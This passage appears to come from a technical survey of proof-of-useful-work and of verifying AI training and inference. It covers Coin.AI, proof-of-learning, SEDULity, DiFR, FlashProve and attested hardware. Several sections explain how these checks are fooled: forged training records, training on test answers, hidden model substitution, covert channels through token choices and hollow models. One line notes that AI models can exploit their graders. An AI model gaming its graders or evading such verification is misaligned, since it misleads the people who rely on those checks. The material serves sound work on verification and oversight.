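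A customer could still try to design a problem that only they can search quickly. Fitzi and colleagues give an example in which each run amounts to decrypting a random message and only the customer has the key, so the customer does almost no work per run beyond the first hash test. The protocol therefore assumes that runs take everyone about the same amount of work. Fitzi and colleagues consider this reasonable for simple search methods, but their example shows that it cannot hold for every problem. If the assumption fails completely, they can still prove the protocol secure, but only if honest miners control close to three quarters of the computing power instead of a little over half.

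### A quarter of the computation

Fitzi and colleagues measure usefulness by multiplying two fractions. The first is the share of the miners' computation that goes into the search, which is at most half because the first hash test takes as much computation as the longest possible run. The second compares the search's efficiency with that of the best known method for the same problem. In experiments on a standard planning problem from AI research, their search took about twice as many steps as ordinary WalkSAT, so this fraction is also about half.

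Multiplying these together shows that a customer who ran WalkSAT on their own computer would need only about a quarter of the computation. Fitzi and colleagues suggest that the rest of the computation lets anyone verify the search, which could be valuable for scheduling a sports tournament or assigning junior doctors to hospitals. That is plausible for a few problems, but most businesses that plan delivery routes don't need to prove to the public that they searched properly.

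In the trivial scheme with c = 1, half of the computation is also hashing. But a miner in Ofelimos cannot skip the useful half, because the final hash depends on its outcome. This improves on the 2017 definition, which allowed the useful part and the hard part to be separate.

But miners can still withhold some of the benefit. Under the protocol, they are supposed to publish the best result from all their runs, and Fitzi and colleagues acknowledge that a miner who does not would make the system less useful without endangering its security. The usefulness measure also does not depend on who posted the problem, so one that a miner invented for itself could have the same score as one from a hospital.

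In November 2025, Fitzi, Kiayias and colleagues reported in *Efficient and Proof-of-Useful-Work Friendly Local-Search for Distributed Consensus* that Ofelimos's original search was particularly wasteful in steep regions, where solutions improve rapidly. This is probably because a miner makes many runs from the same starting point and keeps only one result. When almost any run would improve the solution, it is better to accept one and move on. They proposed a replacement, Frequently Rerandomized Local Search, which fits into Ofelimos and keeps its security. They adapted leading search methods to it for two practical problems, scheduling jobs that share limited resources and choosing warehouse locations, and found that the adapted methods performed well.

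### Who writes the search method

Ofelimos can handle many kinds of problem, but for each kind somebody has to write procedures that choose starting points, decide which candidates to continue from, explore, score the results and stop. In *Exploring Arbitrary Real-life Problems in Proof-of-Useful-Work*, Davidović, Todorović and colleagues looked at what it would take to let customers submit any optimisation problem. They think it is unrealistic to expect customers from industry to supply a suitable solver, and warn that customers who have to supply one may prefer an ordinary cloud service. General-purpose solvers exist, but they are usually less efficient than specialised ones.

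Davidović and colleagues suggest having a chatbot identify the type of problem from the customer's description, and paying developers to write any solver that is missing. The customer might have to confirm that the chatbot understood the problem. Checking the solver is harder, and the researchers know of no measure that would show whether a solver for an arbitrary problem is correct. Developers could also cheat by creating artificial demand for a solver they had already written for their own use, then collecting the reward.

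The 2017 definitions also leave open how to verify the effort of a miner who works on a problem and fails to solve it. Ofelimos addresses this by rewarding the search itself, but only for problems that already have a search method.

### When the product is a proof

Checking is much simpler when customers order cryptographic proofs, as in the auction that Wang and colleagues studied. Making a SNARK, a short proof of this kind, can take tens of minutes and tens of gigabytes of memory, even on a powerful computer. People already pay others to make SNARKs, so the work already has a use.

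Oleksak, Gazdik and colleagues (2025), in *SNARKChain*, designed a currency in which miners produce SNARKs that customers have ordered. A customer submits a circuit, which is a computation broken down into additions and multiplications called gates, and pays a fee that rises with its complexity. To give slower miners a chance, the protocol holds a lottery after each proof, in which the probability of winning is

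P = C/κ

Here C is the number of gates in the circuit and κ is the difficulty. If κ is 100 million, a proof for a circuit of a million gates has a 1% chance of winning the block, and one for five million gates has a 5% chance. This is fair only if gate counts reflect how much work it takes to make a proof. A miner who found a type of circuit that took unusually little work for its size would have an advantage.

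To prevent theft, each proof includes a fingerprint of the miner's current block and builds on the miner's previous proof for that block. This also stops the miner from moving a proof to another block, so miners who lose the race have to discard their proofs, even though these are correct and customers are waiting for them. If ten equally fast miners compete for the same block, about nine-tenths of the work is wasted.

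Oleksak and colleagues considered giving miners better odds for proofs they had already completed, but this would favour the largest miners. Instead, they divided the orders into groups and let the chain split into parallel branches, one for each group. Miners in different groups do not duplicate each other's work, though those in the same group still do. The system also supports only public inputs, so it gives up secrecy, one of the main reasons for using such proofs.

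Oleksak and colleagues list ten properties that a proof of useful work needs, including fast checking, adjustable difficulty and protection against solutions prepared in advance. None of the ten requires the customer to be independent of the miner, so a miner could still act as its own customer.

### Aleo and Nockchain

Aleo, a project that began in 2019, tried to secure a currency by having miners make zero-knowledge proofs. According to 0xResearch's *Nockchain's bet on useful work*, one participant came to dominate Aleo's test network through selfish mining, in which a miner keeps new blocks secret to get a head start on the next ones. Miners could also reuse earlier work, so a proof was not reliable evidence of new computation. The team switched to proof of stake, with a separate puzzle that rewards people for making proofs.

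Nockchain, which launched in May 2025, prevents such reuse by deriving a new computation from the block and a fresh nonce at every attempt. The miner must run this computation and prove it from scratch. Miners had made more than a billion proofs by spring 2026, but 0xResearch notes that these did not yet have market value of their own. Letting the protocol choose the instances had solved the security problem, but it produced proofs that nobody had requested. Nockchain's designers planned to switch to matrix multiplication, hoping that miners could use AI computations they were already selling.

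### Which obstacles are theorems

Merlina and colleagues concluded in 2024 that usefulness is in "direct conflict" with many of the properties a network needs, and that no proposed design had all of them. This is an observation about existing designs and does not prove that a better one is impossible. They do not claim their list of properties is complete, and they describe some as sufficient but not necessary.

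They object to fixed-length jobs such as matrix multiplication, but mention a possible remedy, which is to vary the difficulty slightly from block to block. A year later, Komargodski and Weinstein published another remedy, in which the intermediate results of a multiplication give the miner chances to win the block.

The dilemma over who chooses the problem is also an observation. Ball and colleagues' disguise and Ofelimos's random seeds both let a customer choose a problem without giving miners much room to exploit it, though the disguise multiplies the work several hundredfold and the seeds roughly fourfold. Davidović and colleagues point out that there is no general test for solvers, but this too is a gap in current knowledge that someone might fill.

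The trivial scheme's weakness, however, follows from simple arithmetic, and no choice of c removes it. Demirel's result about free pseudonyms is also a theorem.

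## Training a model as the work, 2019 to 2025

Machine learning looked like an ideal source of useful work. Training an AI model means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output, over many passes through a set of examples. This takes a lot of computation, and companies already pay for it. Testing the model on examples it has not seen takes much less. An image classifier might be trained for 200 passes through 50,000 images and then tested on 10,000 others. Since training takes about three times as much computation per image as testing, the full training run takes about 3,000 times as much computation as the test.

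### Coin.AI: a block for an accurate model

*Coin.AI* (Baldominos and Saez, 2019) describes a currency whose miners train neural networks. Holders of the currency propose problems, each with training examples, validation examples and a measure of accuracy. Other holders add their support, and the protocol picks a problem at random, giving more weight to problems whose supporters own more coins. Each miner then hashes the previous block's fingerprint, some payments and a nonce. The hash determines the design of the neural network that the miner must train, including the number and size of its layers. A miner whose model reaches the required accuracy can add the block. If nobody succeeds, the required accuracy gradually falls until somebody does.

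Baldominos and Saez also considered raising the requirement after each block. They acknowledged that nobody can tell how much harder this makes the task, and that even a slight increase could make it impossible.

Coin.AI's miners all work on the same problem, and the network keeps only the winner's model. With five equally fast miners, four-fifths of the training is wasted. Cao, Doger and Ulukus (2025), who proposed a later design called *SEDULity*, point out that this also weakens security, because an attacker has to outpace only one miner, not all five combined. They add that letting a hash choose the neural network's design severely reduces the quality of the models.

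Holders of Coin.AI's coin decide what is useful, but they don't pay for the training, so their votes are weak evidence of demand. Nobody had tested that demand by 2022, when *Challenges of Proof-of-Useful-Work (PoUW)* noted that Coin.AI was still an academic proposal.

### Seeing the test in advance

A test score is evidence of a useful model only if the miner did not have the answers. Coin.AI has no step that hides the validation examples, so a miner can train directly on them. A model that has memorised 1,000 answers gets all of them right, but may do no better than guessing on the next example. It would still win the block, probably well before a model that had learned the task honestly. (AI models can exploit their own graders in a similar way.)

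Miners can also reuse old models. Coin.AI checks that a model has the design determined by the hash, but not when the miner trained it. As long as the problem stays the same, a miner with a good stored model can try different nonces until the hash produces that model's design. Under the example design rules that Baldominos and Saez give, about one hash in 115 million produces a particular small network with one layer of 32 image filters and one layer of 64 units. A computer that tries a million hashes a second would need about two minutes to find one.

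Cao and colleagues describe another design from 2019, Proof-of-Deep-Learning, in which the network releases the test data only after miners submit fingerprints of their trained models. A miner who continues training after the release ends up with a model that doesn't match the fingerprint. This stops ordinary miners from seeing the test data early, but whoever supplied it could still share it with a friend who mines. The method also depends on a deadline. Someone who joins the network later cannot tell from the record alone whether the fingerprints arrived before the test data came out.

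### Proof-of-learning: repeating part of the training

A verifier can check how a worker trained a model instead of judging the finished model. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed a way to do this without repeating the whole training run. The method had two intended uses, neither of them a currency. A company could prove that it had trained a model that a thief also claimed to own, or a customer could check training that it had paid others to do. In the second case, the customer chooses the model and the data, so somebody clearly wants the result.

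The worker normally starts with random weights and trains in small steps. Each step uses a batch of examples to calculate the gradient, which shows how changes in the weights would affect the model's errors. The worker then updates the weights:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

Every k training steps, the worker saves a copy of the model's weights, called a checkpoint, in a record. The record also contains the training settings, a list of the examples used in each step, and hashes of those examples. The worker encrypts the record so that only the verifier can read it, signs it, and publishes it with a timestamp, which prevents anyone else from copying it and claiming to have been first.

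The verifier begins with a statistical test of whether the starting weights look random. Without this test, a thief could start from a stolen model, train it for a few more steps and claim to have had a lucky start. The verifier then looks for the largest changes between neighbouring checkpoints in each pass through the data. For each change it selects, it loads the earlier checkpoint, repeats the k steps and compares the result with the later checkpoint. It accepts the stretch if

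distance between the two results ≤ δ

where δ is a tolerance fixed in advance.

In the main experiments, one pass took 390 steps and a full run took 200 passes, or 78,000 steps. If the worker saves a checkpoint every 100 steps and the verifier checks one 100-step stretch per pass, the verifier repeats 20,000 steps. That is about a quarter of the training, far more than the single hash needed to verify Bitcoin's proof of work.

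The tolerance is necessary because graphics cards and their software introduce small numerical differences, which grow as they do in BOINC's physical simulations. Jia and colleagues measured these differences on ResNet-20, a small image-recognition network, using CIFAR-10, a collection of images in ten categories. When they repeated one training step at a time, the difference was about 0.1% of the distance between two independently trained models. When they repeated the whole run from the same starting weights, with the same examples in the same order, it was about 96%. Software settings meant to remove the randomness reduced this only to about 57% and made the model more than a percentage point less accurate.

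### Accepted records without honest training

Jia and colleagues argued from analysis and experiments that forging a record would take at least as much computation as training. Five months later, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021) reported a counterexample in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*. They started with a finished model and constructed a false history for it by exploiting the tolerance and slightly altering the training data.

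They tested this on CIFAR-10, the similar CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, and ten categories from ImageNet, which has larger images. Their first method failed, but two others produced records that met the verification standard in less time than honest training took. On CIFAR-10, the better method worked when the false history had between about 1,000 and 6,000 steps. Shorter histories produced errors that were too large, and longer ones took more time to produce than the real training.

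Several of proof-of-learning's designers replied in a blog post, *Are adversarial examples against proof-of-learning adversarial?* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022). They conceded that the method had weaknesses but disputed the experiment. Zhang and colleagues had let the attacker save checkpoints 100 steps apart, although the verifier is supposed to choose the interval. With an interval of 10, the attack failed on CIFAR-100. The numerical differences were also about ten times smaller than in the original work, which suggested that Zhang and colleagues had created and checked the records on the same machine. The designers recommended timestamping every record and publishing only fingerprints of the training data, so that attackers could not alter the originals.

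Three months later, a larger group that included the same designers published *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022). This time they had themselves found a forgery that needed much less computation. It worked on both CIFAR collections, did not need the original data or control over the checkpoint interval, and passed even when the verifier checked every update. With checkpoints 100 steps apart, it took at most about a three-hundredth of the computation of honest training.

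The underlying problem was that the tolerance δ stayed the same however little the model changed. Suppose δ is 1. If an honest stretch of training moves the weights by a distance of 40 and the verifier's repetition ends up 0.5 away, that is good evidence that the worker did the training. But if the record claims a movement of only 0.3 and the repetition moves the weights 0.2 in the opposite direction, the results are also 0.5 apart, so the verifier accepts the record even though the repetition contradicts it.

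The researchers also exploited the rule that the verifier checks the largest changes. A worker who knows the rule can do a little real training that is certain to be checked and fabricate the rest. Checking every update would prevent this second attack, but not the first.

Their main fix made the tolerance proportional to the size of the update. In the example, the difference would then have to be smaller than 0.2, so the false stretch would fail. This stopped all the attacks known at the time, but the group could not prove that it would stop future ones. Proving that would require a better understanding of how numerical noise affects training. Zhang and colleagues had suggested replacing the repetition with a cryptographic proof, but expected the overhead to be overwhelming.

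The researchers also tried to use less computation than training required to construct a fully valid training history that led to someone else's finished model. They failed, but could not prove that it was impossible. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed proof-of-learning that withstands deliberate forgery as an unsolved problem.

### SEDULity: the block decides the order of the examples

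A currency needs a reliable training record and a way to stop miners from using the same record twice. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) adapted the method to mining and considered attackers who already had a trained model. It aimed to make cheating unprofitable rather than impossible. Cao and colleagues built on it in December 2025. They objected that its miners still raced to finish the same job, and that others could steal a miner's proof because it did not include the miner's identity.

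In SEDULity, customers supply the model, the data and the training settings, and lock up a payment. The network assigns jobs to workers at random, and each worker puts down a deposit. Before each stage of training, the worker assembles a block that includes their identity and a fingerprint of the current weights. The block's hash determines the order of the training examples. After the stage, the worker hashes the new weights together with the previous block's fingerprint. If the result is low enough, the worker can add the block to the chain. Otherwise, they go on to the next stage with a new block.

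This addresses the trade-off that Merlina and colleagues described, in which mixing block data into a job may spoil the customer's answer. A different order of examples gives different weights, but customers usually don't care which order the worker used. A thief who substitutes their own name changes the order and has to train the stage again. Workers can also do different jobs at the same time, so the network does not discard the losers' models.

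When someone adds a block, everyone else downloads the data and weights and repeats that one training stage. A small group of verifiers separately checks randomly selected stages from each finished job. A worker who skipped some of the training loses the payment if any of the selected stages is wrong.

Suppose a worker skips a tenth of the stages and the verifiers check two. The worker passes 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and finishes in 90% of the normal time, so they earn on average 0.81/0.9, or 90%, of an honest worker's hourly rate. With only one check, they would earn the same hourly rate as an honest worker. Cao and colleagues prove that two or more checks make full honesty the most profitable choice, even without a fine, if honest work is profitable and every check of a skipped stage exposes the cheat.

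As in Truebit, verifiers might not bother to check. SEDULITY therefore has workers secretly train some stages in one of two alternative ways, and pays verifiers a bonus for identifying which. The checks become less reliable, because a cheat who claims to have used an alternative may escape a check half the time. Fines are then necessary, but with five checks per job, a fine of 1/31 of the payment is enough.

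### Exact matches and small test cases

The proof relies on checks that recognise false training, which proof-of-learning's checks failed to do. SEDULity leaves no margin of error to exploit, because the verifier's weights must have exactly the same fingerprint as the worker's. But honest workers could then fail because of numerical noise. SEDULity dismisses this problem in a footnote, on the grounds that miners could use the same software or compare only the most significant digits.

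Jia and colleagues' results make this doubtful, and rounding does not fully solve the problem. The values 0.12349 and 0.12351 are very close, but become 0.123 and 0.124 when rounded to three decimals. ResNet-20 has about 270,000 weights. If each had a one in 100,000 chance of rounding differently, the fingerprints would match only about 7% of the time. Identical hardware and carefully controlled software might avoid this, but they would restrict who could take part. (Verifiers face similar numerical differences when they check the output of a finished model.)

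Cao and colleagues tested the design in a simulation of 1,000 miners with made-up workloads, without training any models. At the best setting, 86.8% of the training computation contributed to customers' models without repeating earlier work. The network therefore needed about 15% more computation than the useful training alone, not counting hashing and downloads.

Waiting for downloads also weakens security, because honest miners pause to check each block while an attacker can keep working. In one simulation, blocks arrived every 17.3 stages on average and most miners needed four stages to check one. Cao and colleagues' formula implies that an attacker would then need about 43% of the computing power, not half. They compare this simulation to training a 10-megabyte model on 20 megabytes of handwritten digits, with miners who download 5 megabytes a second. A 20-gigabyte dataset would take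 more than an hour to download at that speed, compared with four seconds for the digits.

SEDULity makes self-dealing harder than it is in the compute marketplaces. A customer who controls a tenth of the workers gets their own job back about one time in ten, and otherwise pays a stranger to do it. The network still has no way to check whether a customer has any use for the model. The simulation also assumed there were always enough jobs. If jobs ran out, the waiting workers would retrain stages they had already finished for another chance at a block, and the network would reward training that nobody had ordered.

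## Proving that a model was run as promised, 2022 to 2026

Most people who pay for AI buy inference, which means they send text to a trained model that somebody else runs and pay for each token (a word or part of a word) the model reads or writes. Since these customers pay full price, outside demand is less of a problem here than it was for prime chains or rented disks. Job binding is harder because the customer orders an answer from a particular model but receives only text. The provider can save money through model substitution, which means producing that text with a smaller model or a compressed copy of the right one.

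### Eleven endpoints out of thirty-one

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao et al., 2024) tested 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models in the summer of 2024. Meta has published Llama's weights, so the researchers could run the genuine models themselves and compare the replies. The replies from 11 endpoints did not match.

A single reply can't reveal a mismatch, because language models choose their words partly at random. The test therefore compares two collections of replies to the same prompts, one from the endpoint and one from the reference model. It measures the similarity of two replies by counting the positions at which they have the same character or token, and then calculates

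distance = average similarity within the reference replies + average similarity within the endpoint's replies − 2 × average similarity between the two groups

Suppose the reference replies agree with one another at 40% of positions and the endpoint's replies at 44%, but replies from different groups agree at only 38%. The distance is 0.40 + 0.44 − 2 × 0.38 = 0.08. If both groups came from the same model, the three averages would be about equal and the distance close to zero. A tester can shuffle the replies between the groups many times and recalculate the distance each time to see how large a distance chance alone can produce.

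The 11 mismatches are unlikely to be due to chance, since 31 tests would produce only one or two if each had a 5% rate of false alarms. But a mismatch doesn't prove fraud, because the company may have compressed the model, fine-tuned it, added a watermark or made a mistake. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) mentions a bug at Anthropic that went undetected for weeks and sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English prompts. It also cites an evaluation of companies that served the Chinese model Kimi K2, in which some companies' versions were only 61% to 72% similar to a reference version in how they used software tools.

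The test can also miss real changes. With about ten replies per prompt, its median detection rate was 77% across the changes that Gao and colleagues tried. A provider can lower this rate by using the cheaper model for fewer requests. The distance is proportional to the square of the share of altered replies, so using the cheaper model for only a tenth of requests cuts it to a hundredth, here from 0.08 to 0.0008.

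### Why honest reruns disagree

A more direct check is to run the same prompt through the same model and see whether it produces the same text. Even an honest provider would often fail this check, because of the same rounding differences that affected BOINC and proof-of-learning. These differences arise because the rounded result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. For example, on a machine that keeps three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two fours first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

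On a graphics card, the order depends on the type of card, the software, and how many other requests the card is processing at once. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts, and other customers' tokens can affect which expert handles a given token.

The differences are tiny, but they can change which of two closely scored words the model picks, and that changes the rest of the reply. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test by Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab, who ran one prompt 1,000 times through a model with 235 billion parameters. Although the model was set to pick the highest-scoring token every time, it produced 80 different replies.

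Software that fixes the order of the additions can make reruns identical on one type of card, though an early version processed about 20% fewer tokens per second. The software does not help when the provider and the verifier use different types of card.

### DiFR: rerunning with the same random numbers

Karvonen and colleagues accept that small differences will remain, and instead remove the provider's freedom to choose among plausible replies. A language model gives every possible next token a score. Most serving software then adds a random number to each score, multiplied by a setting called the temperature, and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed, so a provider and a verifier who agree on the seed draw the same ones. The verifier feeds the prompt and the finished reply into its own copy of the model and calculates, for each token,

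gap = highest total − total of the provider's token

Suppose the scores for "red", "blue" and "green" are 2.0, 1.5 and 0.3, the random numbers are 0.1, 0.9 and 0.2, and the temperature is 1. The totals are 2.1, 2.4 and 0.5, so the model should write "blue", which has the highest total. The gap is 0 if the provider wrote "blue", 0.3 if it wrote "red" and 1.9 if it wrote "green". Rounding can change an honest provider's choice only when two totals are almost tied, so an honest provider's gaps are rarely above 0, and those that are above 0 are small.

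In the experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. A model compressed to 4 bits per weight has slightly wrong scores everywhere, so it picks a different token more often and by larger margins. Averaging these margins over 300 tokens distinguished compressed models from honest ones almost without error. Smaller changes are harder to detect. When Karvonen and colleagues allowed two types of card, the differences between honest runs of one model, Qwen3-30B, partly hid a change in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1.

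The provider does no extra work. The verifier needs a graphics card and a copy of the weights, but it can process the finished reply all at once instead of token by token, so a full check often takes roughly a fifth to a third of the original computing time. Checking any sample of replies is enough to catch a provider who always serves a compressed model. At temperature zero there are no random numbers to agree on, so customers can already use the method on any company that serves a public model. Karvonen and colleagues tried it on several that offered a small Llama model.

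A provider who tampers with one reply in ten thousand would probably escape such a check. The tolerance for rounding also lets a dishonest provider choose either token in a near-tie and use those choices to smuggle out information. Statistical checks can limit how much information leaks but cannot stop it completely.

VeriLLM, a September 2025 protocol for networks of computers owned by strangers, also reruns finished replies in one pass and tolerates small numerical differences. Its designers estimate that a check takes about 1% of the computation of the original inference, far less than a fifth. The gap probably depends on how many replies a provider writes at once. A card writing a single reply spends most of its time waiting for weights to arrive from its memory, so checking the reply is much more efficient than writing it. A busy data centre writes many replies at once and wastes much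 less time, so checking saves less. VeriLLM uses the same workers for inference and checking and hides which task they are doing, so they can't take care with only one of them. It still needs at least one honest verifier.

### Fingerprints from inside the model

A provider can also send evidence of the model's activations, the long lists of intermediate numbers it produces while processing a token. In an earlier method, TOPLOC, the provider records the 128 largest activations from the last hidden layer, and the verifier reruns the model and compares. Karvonen and colleagues' version mixes the activations in random proportions to produce a shorter list. It needed only two tokens to detect 4-bit compression and sent 25% to 75% less data than existing methods. Evidence of this kind doesn't require a shared seed and typically adds 5 to 20 bytes per token.

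Activation fingerprints have a serious loophole, however. A dishonest provider can generate the reply with a cheap model, run the expensive model once over the finished text, and send the activations from that run. The fingerprints are genuine and match the text, although the expensive model did not generate it. The provider still saves money because a model can process existing text several times faster than it can generate new text. DiFR closes this loophole by checking the choice of each token.

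Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) have the provider commit to a record of the whole computation, and the verifier checks a small random sample of it. This takes milliseconds, but the assurance is weaker. If 1% of the entries are wrong and the verifier checks 100 at random, it has a 37% chance of finding no errors. The method best suits a provider who has put down a deposit, as in the compute marketplaces, because even occasional checks deter cheating if the deposit is large enough.

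### Checking without the weights

Rerunning a model requires its weights, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep secret. A zero-knowledge proof lets customers check, without seeing the weights, that a reply came from the promised model.

The provider first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint of one exact set of weights. The model's architecture (the number, type and size of its layers) is also public. With each reply, or whenever a customer demands it, the provider supplies a proof that this architecture, run with weights that match the commitment, turns the prompt into that reply. The proof reveals nothing else about the weights. A provider who switches to a cheaper model after publishing the commitment can no longer produce valid proofs.

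The customer can check such a statement with far less computation than the model used, because there are shortcuts for checking a calculation that do not exist for performing it. The bakery's matrices give a simple example. The worker reports that

[2 1; 0 3] × [4 1; 2 5] = [10 7; 6 15]

To check the answer without repeating the full multiplication, the verifier picks two random numbers, say 1 and 2, and uses them to combine the columns of the second matrix and of the reported answer. The second matrix gives 4 + 2 = 6 and 2 + 10 = 12. Applying the first matrix to those gives 2 × 6 + 12 = 24 and 3 × 12 = 36. The reported answer gives 10 + 14 = 24 and 6 + 30 = 36, which agrees. For matrices with a thousand rows and columns, this check takes three million multiplications instead of a billion, and a wrong answer is very unlikely to pass. The provider must not know the random numbers in advance,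 or it could invent an answer that fits them. Real systems therefore derive them from a hash of everything the provider has already committed to.

A proof system turns every operation in the model into equations and checks random combinations of them. It uses whole numbers with fixed rounding rules, so every computer that runs the model correctly gets exactly the same result. Unlike proof-of-learning, it therefore doesn't have to allow a margin of error that a cheater could exploit. But providers normally serve customers using faster, less predictable arithmetic, so the version of the model they can prove may occasionally produce a different token from the one they served.

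Making the proof is the slow part. Karvonen and colleagues list a system that took 2,646 seconds per token for a Llama model with 7 billion parameters. Another system, zkLLM, took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, 2,000 tokens would take more than 18 days if each token needed its own proof.

NanoZK proves a model's computation one layer at a time. For models up to the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, each layer takes 43 seconds to prove. The proof is 6.9 kilobytes and takes 23 milliseconds to check. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers, so one machine proving them in turn would need about nine minutes. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) cites a rival system, zkGPT, that proved a GPT-2 computation in about 22 seconds with 32 processor threads. NanoZK's advantage is therefore mainly for the customer, who receives a small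 proof and can check it quickly. The smallest GPT-2 has only about 124 million parameters, while the models that people now pay for can have hundreds of billions.

### FlashProve

On 2 November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve, which the company's researchers built with colleagues from EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters. For each token, the model's expert layers use one shared expert and one of 128 others, so only about 17 billion parameters are active. FlashProve covers the active experts' computation and checks that the model selected them correctly, without revealing which ones they were.

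Committing to the weights took about 39 minutes. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that one commitment lasts for roughly 16 million requests and that each customer downloads 6.5 megabytes once. Each request then comes with an 18.78-megabyte proof, several thousand times the size of the text it covers. Checking the proof takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads or 21 seconds on one, and requires no graphics card.

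The only earlier proof for the same model came from an open-source system called VerInf. 孙 (2026), in *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包*, a Chinese summary of the FlashProve technical report, gives its results as well:

| System | What it proved | Time to make the proof | Size of the proof | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NanoZK | One layer of a model up to GPT-2's size | 43 seconds | 6.9 kilobytes | 23 milliseconds |
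| VerInf | 1,000 tokens of Llama 4 Maverick | 14.3 hours | 93.6 gigabytes | 17.7 hours |
| FlashProve | 1,024 tokens of Llama 4 Maverick | 58 seconds | 18.78 megabytes | 17 seconds |

VerInf ran on a DGX Spark, a small desktop computer, and FlashProve on an H100, a data-centre card. The hardware therefore explains part of the difference in speed, but not the difference in size.

The H100 is more efficient when it processes several requests together, because they share some of the work of checking the weights. It took about 223 seconds for 24 proofs, or 9.3 seconds each. Anthropic reports this as 110 tokens per second, which counts all 1,024 tokens in each request's window, including the prompt. In the main test, however, each proof checked only the first output token after the prompt, confirming that the committed model gave it the highest score. Counting only those tokens, the H100 verified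 one about every nine seconds.

The proof has to cover the model's computation for the whole window anyway, and 孙 reports that the researchers could not measure any increase in proving time when they checked every token of the replies. The speed was then 39.1 tokens per second, counting only the tokens of the replies, which implies replies of about 360 tokens. FlashProve can check every token this way because it starts only after the reply is complete. Earlier estimates of weeks for a single reply assumed a separate proof for every token.

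Even so, in the researchers' tests on eight H100s, FlashProve needed about 72 times as much GPU time to prove requests as vLLM, a popular program for serving models, needed to process them. The ratio rose to about 94 when vLLM was at its busiest. At these ratios, proving a request that costs a tenth of a cent to process would add 7 to 9 cents. Both ratios are based on the speed at which vLLM processes input. Generating output takes longer per token, so the proof for a long reply would cost a smaller multiple of what the reply cost to produce.

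A window of 1,024 tokens is also too short for many uses of language models, such as discussing a long document. Customers receive the proof only after the reply, so they may act on a manipulated answer before they can check it. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a design for commercial services, requires about 32 bytes of storage per parameter, or 12.8 terabytes for a model with 400 billion parameters.

The software could contain mistakes. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, helped to write it, and the team used the proof checker Lean to verify the main security guarantees. But Pogorelec notes that the system exists as a paper, a Lean protocol and running code, and that Anthropic does not promise that all three match. *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company's description of the work as "intermediate progress". *Anthropic працює над системою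 для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026) reports that there were no plans to use it at Anthropic or any other laboratory.

Some methods provide part of the same assurance with less computation. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) adds a check to systems in which the provider computes on a disguised prompt that it cannot read. The check requires little extra computation. For a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, this approach was about 15 times as fast as a zero-knowledge proof, though with weaker guarantees.

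### What a proved reply is good for

At such prices, customers would probably reserve proofs for cases where a substitution would do serious harm. A company could prove a random sample of its replies to check whether an intruder had tampered with a server. An independent laboratory that had tested a model for safety could confirm that the company was serving the same model to the public.

Anthropic also suggests proving that a model looked for something and failed to find it. Before releasing software, a developer could prove that a particular model had spent at least a million tokens examining it without finding a vulnerability. This partly answers the question, left open by the 2017 definitions of useful work, of how to reward a worker whose honest search finds nothing. Somebody still has to read the prompts and judge whether they would have led a competent model to find a flaw, because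 a million tokens of badly directed effort would produce the same proof.

Regulators could use the proofs too. Some proposals for slowing AI development would let companies use their hardware to serve existing models but not to train stronger ones. A company could prove that it had carried out the inference it declared but not that it had done nothing else, so a regulator would also need to know how much computing power the company had and how much of it the declared inference used.

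### Signatures from the chip

Attested hardware requires neither the rerun nor the zero-knowledge proof. *AViD Workshop 2026*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes how modern processors and some AI chips can supply evidence of which software they are running. When a protected program starts, the chip computes a hash of it and signs the hash with a secret key. The customer checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hash with that of a program experts have inspected. If that program loads only weights with a particular fingerprint, the customer knows which model produced the answer.

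This method usually slows a model by only a few percent, while FlashProve slows it by a factor of 70 or more. It also works with sampling, long documents and ordinary arithmetic, because it doesn't prove any equations.

But the customer has to trust the manufacturer, which could misuse its certificates, or be forced to by a government, to vouch for software that never ran. The customer must also trust that the chip keeps its key secret from its owner, whom the customer doesn't trust and who can take the machine apart in private. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail that extracted such keys from Intel and AMD processors, using less than $1,000 of equipment attached to a server's memory. They could then obtain valid attestations for Nvidia graphics cards while running AI models without any protection.

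Attestation is a sensible choice for a bank or hospital that buys inference from a large cloud company, because the company has a reputation to lose and little reason to attack its own servers in this way. It is riskier for a currency that pays anonymous server owners for each attested answer, because someone with a single stolen key could sign an unlimited number of false answers.

### Hollow models

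A valid zero-knowledge proof shows a customer that the reply came from the committed weights, but not how the provider chose those weights. Gong and colleagues found that a provider can commit to a nominally large model that is effectively small.

Their first construction adds empty layers. Each layer of a language model computes a correction and adds it to the numbers it received:

output = input + correction(input)

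If all the weights in a layer are zero, the correction is zero and the output equals the input. A provider can therefore add 36 layers of zeros to a 12-layer model, advertise it as a 48-layer model, and run only the first 12 layers to produce a reply. If a customer demands a proof, the provider fills in the record for the other 36 layers by copying the same numbers from one to the next. Every equation holds because the full 48-layer model would have produced the same reply.

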